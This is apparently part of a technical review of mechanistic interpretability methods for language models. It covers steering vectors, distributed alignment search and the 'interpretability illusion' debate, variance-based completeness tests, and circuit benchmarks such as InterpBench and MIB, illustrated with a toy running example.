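Braun's summary score for each dataset is the slope of a line fitted to the average effect at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5. This score can't detect a symmetric response, in which +c and −c have the same effect. For x₂, the average effect at strength c is c², so the slope is zero. A better test would apply +c and −c to the same question and average the two changes. That average would be zero for a linear response but not for a symmetric one.

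Tan and colleagues traced part of steering's unreliability to models favouring particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". They also found that the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat, which suggests that the datasets are partly responsible. Braun adds that a large step may push activations outside the range that later layers were trained on, and that the right direction or strength may differ between prompts.

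### Choosing the layer and the strength

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) proposed a way to predict whether steering will work before trying it. The main measure is the logit lens's accuracy at each layer, meaning the share of prompts for which the lens gives the correct next token the highest score.

Billa tested whether logit-lens accuracy predicts steering effects, using 24 concept families, each with two possible answers, in five models. The highest accuracy across layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the continent family had a peak accuracy of 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77. But among families that differed in format and number of answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. So logit-lens accuracy predicts steering effects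 well within a controlled set of similar tasks, but there is much less evidence that it does so across different kinds of task.

Logit-lens accuracy and the steering effect both increase towards the output, so depth explains part of their correlation across layers. After controlling for depth in Gemma-2-2B, the correlation across five larger families was 0.51. For geography, one of the five, it was 0.37 and not significant.

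Billa also trained a small non-linear network at each layer to correct the activation before applying the logit lens. Comparing the accuracy with and without this correction gives three cases:

| Non-linear accuracy | Logit-lens accuracy | Billa's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The concept isn't there yet, so no method can steer it |
| High | Low | The concept is there, but adding a difference of means fails |
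| High | High | Adding a difference of means works |

At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, all five families fell into the middle case. The non-linear accuracy was above 0.7, the logit-lens accuracy was zero, and steering had no effect.

The comparison doesn't establish that such concepts are non-linearly encoded, which is how Billa describes them. The logit lens uses one fixed matrix, while the non-linear network learns from the task. A concept could lie along a single direction and still fall into the middle case if later layers rotate that direction towards the output. The tuned lens, whose correction is linear, made concepts readable two to five layers earlier, so some of the gap is a linear mismatch. A fairer comparison would train a linear map on the same prompts as the non-linear network.

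A vector with a low logit-lens score may still steer a concept by changing later computation. In Billa's own test, steering refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct worked at the middle layer, and the Jacobian-lens swaps changed answers through concepts that never appeared in the model's output. Billa's measure is best at predicting when a vector will directly promote a particular word.

Steering can also fail because of its strength. Hsu and colleagues replaced the fixed strength c with a learned linear function of the activation, so the strength varies by layer and token. Averaged over 11 tasks, this worked better than a fixed strength in all four models they tested and with all three ways of finding the direction.

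The running example shows why this could help with a symmetric response. If the strength is k·x₂ for some positive k, steering changes x₂ to (1 + k)x₂, which pushes it away from zero on whichever side it starts. The output changes by (2k + k²)x₂², which is never negative. The same method fails for x₃, where a step raises the output only if the step has the same sign as x₄x₅. That sign isn't a linear function of the activation, and the average effect is still zero with any linear strength.

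Hsu and colleagues' results don't show whether the responses in their tasks are symmetric, because a learned strength also helps with a linear response if some prompts need stronger steering than others. On several tasks, steering with a learned strength worked even along random directions, although usually less well. So a model can respond to a direction that has no particular connection to the behaviour.

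### Searching for a direction by swapping

Researchers can search for a direction along which swapping activations between inputs has the right effect, instead of taking one from a probe or a difference of means. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced this method, called *distributed alignment search*, in 2023.

It starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm the network follows. In the indirect object task, for example, where John's name appears twice in a sentence about Mary and John, the model might first work out whether the repeated name came first or second, and then choose the other name. The position of the repeated name is an intermediate variable in this algorithm. The search has five steps:

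1. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of dimensions that the variable might occupy.
2. Take two prompts, and use the algorithm to work out what the first prompt's answer would be if the variable had its value from the second.
3. Rotate the activations of both prompts, replace the chosen coordinates of the first with those of the second, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent, over many pairs of prompts, until the network's answers match the algorithm's.
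5. Test the result on new pairs. The share of matching answers is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

This method works for symmetric responses. If the hypothesised variable is x₂², swapping along x₂ gives exactly the right output, because the function squares the swapped-in value. The directions v and −v give the same result because v appears twice in the swap formula. If the variable is the triple product, the search needs three dimensions, one for each factor.

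### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can have the right effect even if the network doesn't normally use the direction. Their toy network takes a number x, computes three activations and combines them:

h = (x, 0, x), and y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x.

The network copies its input to its output through h₃. The first activation, h₁, varies with the input but is *disconnected*, since it has no effect on the output. The second, h₂, is *dormant*: it is always zero, though changing it would change the output.

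The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected activation h₁ with the dormant activation h₂. If we run the network on input 1 and swap in the component along v from input 5, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h₃ would give the same output, but here h₃ hasn't changed. The output changes because swapping along v turns the difference in h₁ between the two inputs into a change in h₂. Ablation and steering along v have the same problem. For example, ablating v sets the output to zero for every input, just as ablating h₃ does.

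Swapping along any unit vector v in this network changes the output by

(v₁ + v₃)(2v₂ + v₃)(x′ − x).

The first factor measures how much the data vary along v, and the second measures how strongly the output depends on v. The swap looks perfect for any direction where their product is 1. Four such directions are h₃ itself, (1, 1, 0)/√2, the line (1, 0, 1)/√2 on which all the data lie, and the output's own direction (0, 2, 1)/√5. A perfect swap therefore doesn't identify a unique direction, even in a completely linear network.

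Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They searched two places for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name. One was the *residual stream* after layer 8, the running vector that every layer adds to. The other was the hidden neurons of layer 8's feed-forward block, which earlier work had found to play little part in this task. That block has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix compresses their activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations don't affect the block's output.

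The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
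| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part that the key attention heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect came from the disconnected part of the direction, and swapping the whole block slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that this direction is an illusion. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part made little difference. The direction there also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient of the attention heads that copy the name, so a first-order method finds roughly the same direction. They attribute this agreement to the almost linear step from the residual stream to those heads' attention scores.

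Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because they tested the directions on new names, places and sentence templates. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward weights with random ones. They expect such directions in most feed-forward blocks between two components that exchange information through the residual stream.

The problem extends to editing facts. Ablating a direction v just before a weight matrix W is the same as replacing W with W − (Wv)vᵀ, so it amounts to a small permanent edit of W. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a rescaled version of ablation closely matched the edits made by ROME, which changes a fact by editing one matrix. Without its disconnected part, the ablation had almost no effect. A successful edit at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model stores the fact there, which may explain why other researchers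 could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several of the researchers behind distributed alignment search reject the word "illusion". Their main argument is that directions everyone accepts also fail the test. In the toy network, h₃ has a disconnected part too, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. If we remove that part from h₃, patching along the rest produces only 20% of the original effect. Patching from input 5 into input 1 then gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

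The same calculation for (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves 40% of the effect, so the supposedly illusory direction does better on this test than the faithful one. Rescaling the remaining part to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do, restores the whole effect for both directions, although Wu and colleagues say it makes the result worse for h₃. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network, because the network's output depends on only one direction. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the feed-forward block's output has 768 dimensions.

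Wu and colleagues also argue that a direction that changes only 4% of answers hasn't captured anything. The preference can fall by about half without changing the model's answer, as when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that consistently shifts the preference by half is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

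Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual recall experiments is stronger. In those experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so a direction that just makes the model output one particular answer would pass the test.

The remaining disagreement is about which parts of a network count as units. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's activations can turn the illusory direction into the one that carries the signal. They still call the direction in GPT-2 illusory because they treat the feed-forward block and the residual stream as separate components with different functions. If we accept those boundaries, their best evidence is that replacing everything in the block, including the direction, had almost no effect, so the block wasn't carrying the signal on normal inputs. Wu and colleagues would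 describe the same facts as two signals inside the block that usually cancel.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, which every signal at a given token position has to pass through, and checking the result against evidence other than the model's final output.

### The cost of giving up linearity

Distributed alignment search rotates the activations, so it can find a variable only if the variable occupies a linear subspace. The network's response along that subspace doesn't have to be linear, as the swap along x₂ showed. But some variables don't have a subspace of their own. In the Othello network, the colour of a disc was the product of whose disc it was and whose turn it was. Swapping both would transfer the colour but also change whose turn it is.

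An obvious solution is to replace the rotation with a flexible non-linear map that has an inverse, swap coordinates after applying the map, and then map back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this makes the test almost meaningless. With no limit on the map, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it, under these conditions:

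- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The proof relies on real inputs leaving much of activation space empty. Since each activation identifies its input, a flexible map can compute the value of any variable from it and store that value in separate coordinates. Swapping those coordinates between two inputs usually gives a combination that no real input produces, so the map can be chosen to send each such combination to an activation with whatever output the algorithm requires. The network's outputs then match the algorithm's because of how the map was chosen, so the match is not evidence of how the network computes its answer.

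The theorem doesn't establish whether such a map can be learned from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. One task for a small trained network was to decide, given two pairs of vectors, whether the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. Rotations matched the expected algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third, while a non-linear map matched it almost perfectly in every layer. But flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy in a network with random weights, so the near-perfect match doesn't by itself show that the third layer holds the variables in a non-linear form.

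They found the same problem with the indirect object task in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet non-linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy on the task.

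That last result favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map can learn some of the task itself.

The choice resembles the one between linear and non-linear probes, and comparing the results with those for an untrained network helps here too. Testing on new data also exposes some false matches. Sutter and colleagues' maps had low accuracy on names that hadn't appeared in training.

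## Testing whether a set of directions is complete

A direction can steer the output reliably, as x₁ does in the running example, even when other directions also matter. To check whether a set of directions is complete, we can keep an activation's projections onto those directions, replace the rest of the activation with values from other inputs, and measure how much the output still varies.

### The explained share

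Let P be the projection onto the span of the directions we have found, so that Px is the part of x we keep. The *explained share* of these directions is

S = 1 − E[Var(f | Px)] / Var(f),

where Var(f | Px) is the variance of the output among inputs with the same Px. If Px determines the output, this variance is zero and S = 1. Estimating S takes three steps:

1. Draw two inputs, x and x′, from the data.
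2. Combine the kept part of x with the rest of x′, which gives x̃ = Px + (x′ − Px′).
3. Run the network on x and x̃, and average (f(x) − f(x̃))² over many pairs.

If the kept part and the rest are independent, half of this average equals E[Var(f | Px)]. The test checks a set of directions at once, whereas Zhang and Wang's reliability score checks the estimated effect of one component.

Engineers use the same quantity to find which inputs to a simulation matter. When the directions are input coordinates, S is a *Sobol index*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. A coordinate's *first-order index* is the share it explains alone. Its *total index* is the share we lose if we resample that coordinate and keep the others fixed.

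### Why adding one direction at a time can stop too early

The table adds the relevant coordinates of the running example one by one.

| Coordinates kept | Variance that remains | Explained share |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 1/4 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 3/4 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 3/4 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 1 | 3/4 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅ | 0 | 1 |

Keeping x₃ and x₄ doesn't help because the product still changes sign with x₅. The product's remaining variance is x₃²x₄², which averages 1. A search that always adds the most helpful coordinate would pick x₂, then x₁, and then find that x₃ helps no more than the irrelevant x₆. If it stops when no single coordinate raises the share, it will miss the product.

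The share itself still gives the right warning. Because the output has no noise, a share of 3/4 means that something is missing.

Removing one coordinate at a time from the full set of ten avoids the problem here. The total index is 1/4 for x₃ and zero for x₆. But removal fails when another part of the network can replace the one removed. In GPT-2 small, backup attention heads take over when researchers disable the heads that normally copy the right name in the indirect object task. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of 0.14 for the main heads and 0.74 for the backups when they patched without controlling for this compensation. When they also held random sets of later components at their original values, the effects were 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

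The search method JuntaLearner patches large sets of heads first and then smaller ones, so it can find effects that appear only when several heads change together. In all three language models tested, this did better on every measure than training on single heads throughout.

A high share can also hide a rare effect. Suppose a trigger adds 10 to the output of the running example on one input in 10,000. This adds about 0.01 to the variance, so directions that ignore the trigger can still have a share of 99.75%. A test on 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of not including the trigger.

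### Resampling, zero and the mean

Researchers sometimes set the rest of the activation to zero or to its mean instead of resampling it. In the running example, both give the same result because every coordinate has mean zero. If we keep only x₁, the output becomes x₁, with a mean squared error of 4. Always guessing 1, the average output, gives the same error, so x₁ seems to explain nothing, although its true share is 1/4. The error is this large because setting x₂ to zero puts the square at its minimum.

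In a real network, replacing so many values can also produce activations unlike any the later layers normally receive. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and we set all but five to zero. Its typical length falls from 64 to about 2.2. Most transformers rescale activations to a standard length before each block of computation, so the five remaining coordinates would reach the next block about 29 times too large. Replacing values with their mean can produce equally unusual activations. If the activations for the days of the week lie on a circle, their mean is the centre, which doesn't correspond to any day.

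Resampling uses only real values, but like the swaps in the previous section, it can combine them in ways that never occur. If x₆ is a noisy copy of x₁, we could avoid this by drawing x₁ only from inputs with a similar x₆. But for the response f = x₁, the test would then give x₆ a positive share, whereas independent resampling correctly gives it zero.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how much the replacement matters for circuits. They made many circuits of equal size by swapping some parts of known circuits in language models for others. They then replaced everything outside each circuit and scored the circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. The table shows how often the better-scoring of two circuits agreed with the model's answers on fewer new prompts.

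| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

This comparison favours resampling, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to measure agreement on new prompts. Restoring some of the original signals that the circuits would normally receive reversed 96 of 100 wrong preferences, which is stronger evidence. Geng and colleagues selected these cases because they were persistent, so the figure doesn't apply to wrong preferences in general.

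### Plots, sign flips and random directions

A *summary plot* shows the output against the projection on one direction, with one point per input. If that direction is complete, the points lie on a curve; otherwise they scatter around it. In the running example, the points rise with x₁ and form a parabola in x₂, with scatter around both trends. Plotted against x₃, they show no trend, but the output's standard deviation grows from 1.7 at x₃ = 0 to 3.5 at x₃ = ±3. For the irrelevant x₆, it is 2 everywhere. A plot can therefore reveal that the output depends on x₃ even though adding x₃ doesn't raise the explained share.

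The pattern is clearer after subtracting the known terms. The remainder f − x₁ − x₂² has a standard deviation of |x₃|, so its plot against x₃ looks like a bow tie. If the output contained only the sign of x₃x₄x₅, the spread would be the same for every x₃, and the plot would show no pattern.

A *sign-flip test* replaces the activation x with x − 2(v·x)v, which reverses the projection on v and leaves the rest unchanged. If the output stays the same on every input, the response along v is even. The steering test with steps of +c and −c also measures symmetry, but around the activation's original value rather than around a projection of zero.

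| Coordinate | Share explained alone | Share lost when resampled | Mean squared change after a sign flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 1/4 | 4 |
| x₆ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sign flip alone can't distinguish x₂ from x₆. Together with resampling, it shows that x₂ matters and that its effect is symmetric. x₃ has a share of zero on its own, but resampling it causes a loss of 1/4, so it matters only in combination with other coordinates. If the data don't centre on zero, the flip should reflect the projection around its mean, and even then it may produce values that never occur in the data.

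The explained share also needs a baseline. In the running example, five random directions in ten dimensions explain 31% of the variance on average, so a method whose five directions explain 35% does little better than chance. Adding irrelevant coordinates to reach 4,096 dimensions lowers the random share to about 0.03%. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so drawing random directions with the same covariance as the data gives a fairer baseline. This baseline can be surprisingly high, as in Hsu and colleagues' comparison of random directions with RFM directions.

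### Networks with known circuits

These tests show whether something is missing, but not whether a method has found the parts the network uses. Checking that requires networks whose workings are known in advance, as XAI-TRIS uses images in which the relevant pixels are known.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built 86 small transformers of this kind. For most of them, they started from a short program, such as one that computes how often a symbol has appeared so far, and assigned each step of the program to a part of the network. They then trained the network to meet three requirements:

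- It gives the right output on normal inputs.
- If they swap an assigned part's activation between two inputs, the output changes as it would in the program.
- If they swap any other part's activation, the output doesn't change.

Without the last requirement, parts outside the intended circuit still affected the output.

Gupta and colleagues tested five search methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which patches connections one at a time and removes those with little effect, did significantly better than three of the others. It did not differ significantly from EAP-IG, the version of edge attribution patching (EAP) that averages gradients along a path. Plain EAP did poorly, perhaps because these networks have very small gradients after training to perfect accuracy. Averaging the gradients seems to have solved this problem.

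*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compared a newer method, CircuitLasso-linear, with EAP and EAP-IG on 16 InterpBench cases. CircuitLasso-linear made as many errors as EAP-IG on 11 cases and differed by at most one error on the other five. For all three methods, 72% to 81% of errors were connections missing from the circuits, and the rest were connections wrongly included.

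Each InterpBench network is tiny and runs a single algorithm, so success there may not carry over to large models. Even in these networks, which parts count as the circuit depends somewhat on the test. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their means, only parts inside the known circuit had an effect, but when they used zeros, parts outside it did too. On ten of these networks, Geng and colleagues' score ranked the worse of two altered circuits higher in 1% to 16% of pairs with resampling and 8% to 70% with zeros.

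### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary language models, but researchers can test proposed ones by intervening on the model. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests circuits this way in four language models and adds one InterpBench-style network whose circuit is known. The tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Every prompt has a fixed alternative prompt that supplies the replacement activations for the intervention.

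To score a method, the benchmark keeps the connections it ranks highest and replaces the rest. If m is the gap between the scores of two competing answers, the *faithfulness* of a circuit C is

F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every connection replaced. The benchmark computes F for circuits ranging from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The *circuit–model distance* is the average of |1 − F| over circuit sizes, so lower is better. For the network with a known circuit, the score is the probability that a method ranks a true connection above a false one.

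| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, path between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, path between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

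Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with paths between inputs performs best on average. On circuit–model distance, it only narrowly beats plain EAP, with about 0.07 against 0.08 across eleven combinations of model and task. Without Qwen-2.5's indirect object task, plain EAP is slightly ahead.

Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain the result. They also note that effects measured one connection at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together. The triple product also measures one connection at a time, so it has the same problem.

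Faithfulness can also miss errors that cancel out across prompts, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues define it so that a circuit scores 1 if it recovers the full model's average result. The explained share avoids this by squaring the differences. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also criticise the benchmark's other summary, the area under the faithfulness curve, because a circuit scores higher if it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. In Gemma-2's indirect object task, EAP-IG scores 3.20 on this measure, although a perfect copy of the model would score 1.

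A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find the directions that encode a variable, such as the country a city is in. Distributed alignment search did best overall, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary coordinates. All methods did poorly at finding the carried digit in two-digit addition, perhaps because the models don't compute it, or because they represent it non-linearly.

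Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that, in later entries, adding a non-linear function to distributed alignment search raised its average accuracy for a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. But on the carried digit, the one non-linear version tested scored 53%, compared with 54% for the original. Arad and colleagues note that Sutter and colleagues' objection to flexible maps applies here too.

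Another entry discarded connections whose estimated effects changed sign when the researchers resampled the training prompts. It matched or beat EAP-IG on most tasks, but for multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. Arad and colleagues suggest that the filter may remove connections with strong but inconsistent effects. Some of these could matter as much as x₃ does in the running example, where the sign of its effect depends on the context.

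Newer methods have improved some scores. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), RelP had the lowest circuit–model distance on three of five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second lowest on the other two. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues reported that JuntaLearner's circuits beat the published circuits of Matryoshka Attribution, another recent method, on circuit–model distance and on two measures of the effect of disabling the circuit.

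### Stability under resampling

A method can score well on one set of prompts and return a different circuit on another. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the circuits found by EAP-IG vary in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They made 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, then ran EAP-IG on each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them.

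| What changed | Average overlap | Answers that differ from the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts from a broader dataset | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72% of their connections. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts, so the last row covers fewer tasks.

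Part of the instability comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied across prompts, with a standard deviation typically about half the mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but connections close to the cut-off can still move in and out of the circuit. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their overlap measure gives these borderline connections the same weight as the central ones.

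Changing the method's settings had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings produced circuits for the greater-than task with an overlap of only 0.09, although each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of answers. The circuits had 10 and 28 connections, so their overlap couldn't have exceeded 0.36. On the indirect-object task, every setting produced a circuit that disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of answers. Differences between circuits that match the model so poorly are weak evidence about whether it has one mechanism or several.

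Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. The same check works for directions, but it should compare the spaces they span. In the running example, the average gradient outer product has eigenvalue 1 for x₁, x₃, x₄ and x₅. The eigenvectors with this eigenvalue can therefore rotate freely among these four coordinates from one sample to the next, while the five-dimensional span stays the same.

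Stability doesn't imply completeness, however. With enough data, the average gradient of the running example finds x₁, and only x₁, in every sample.
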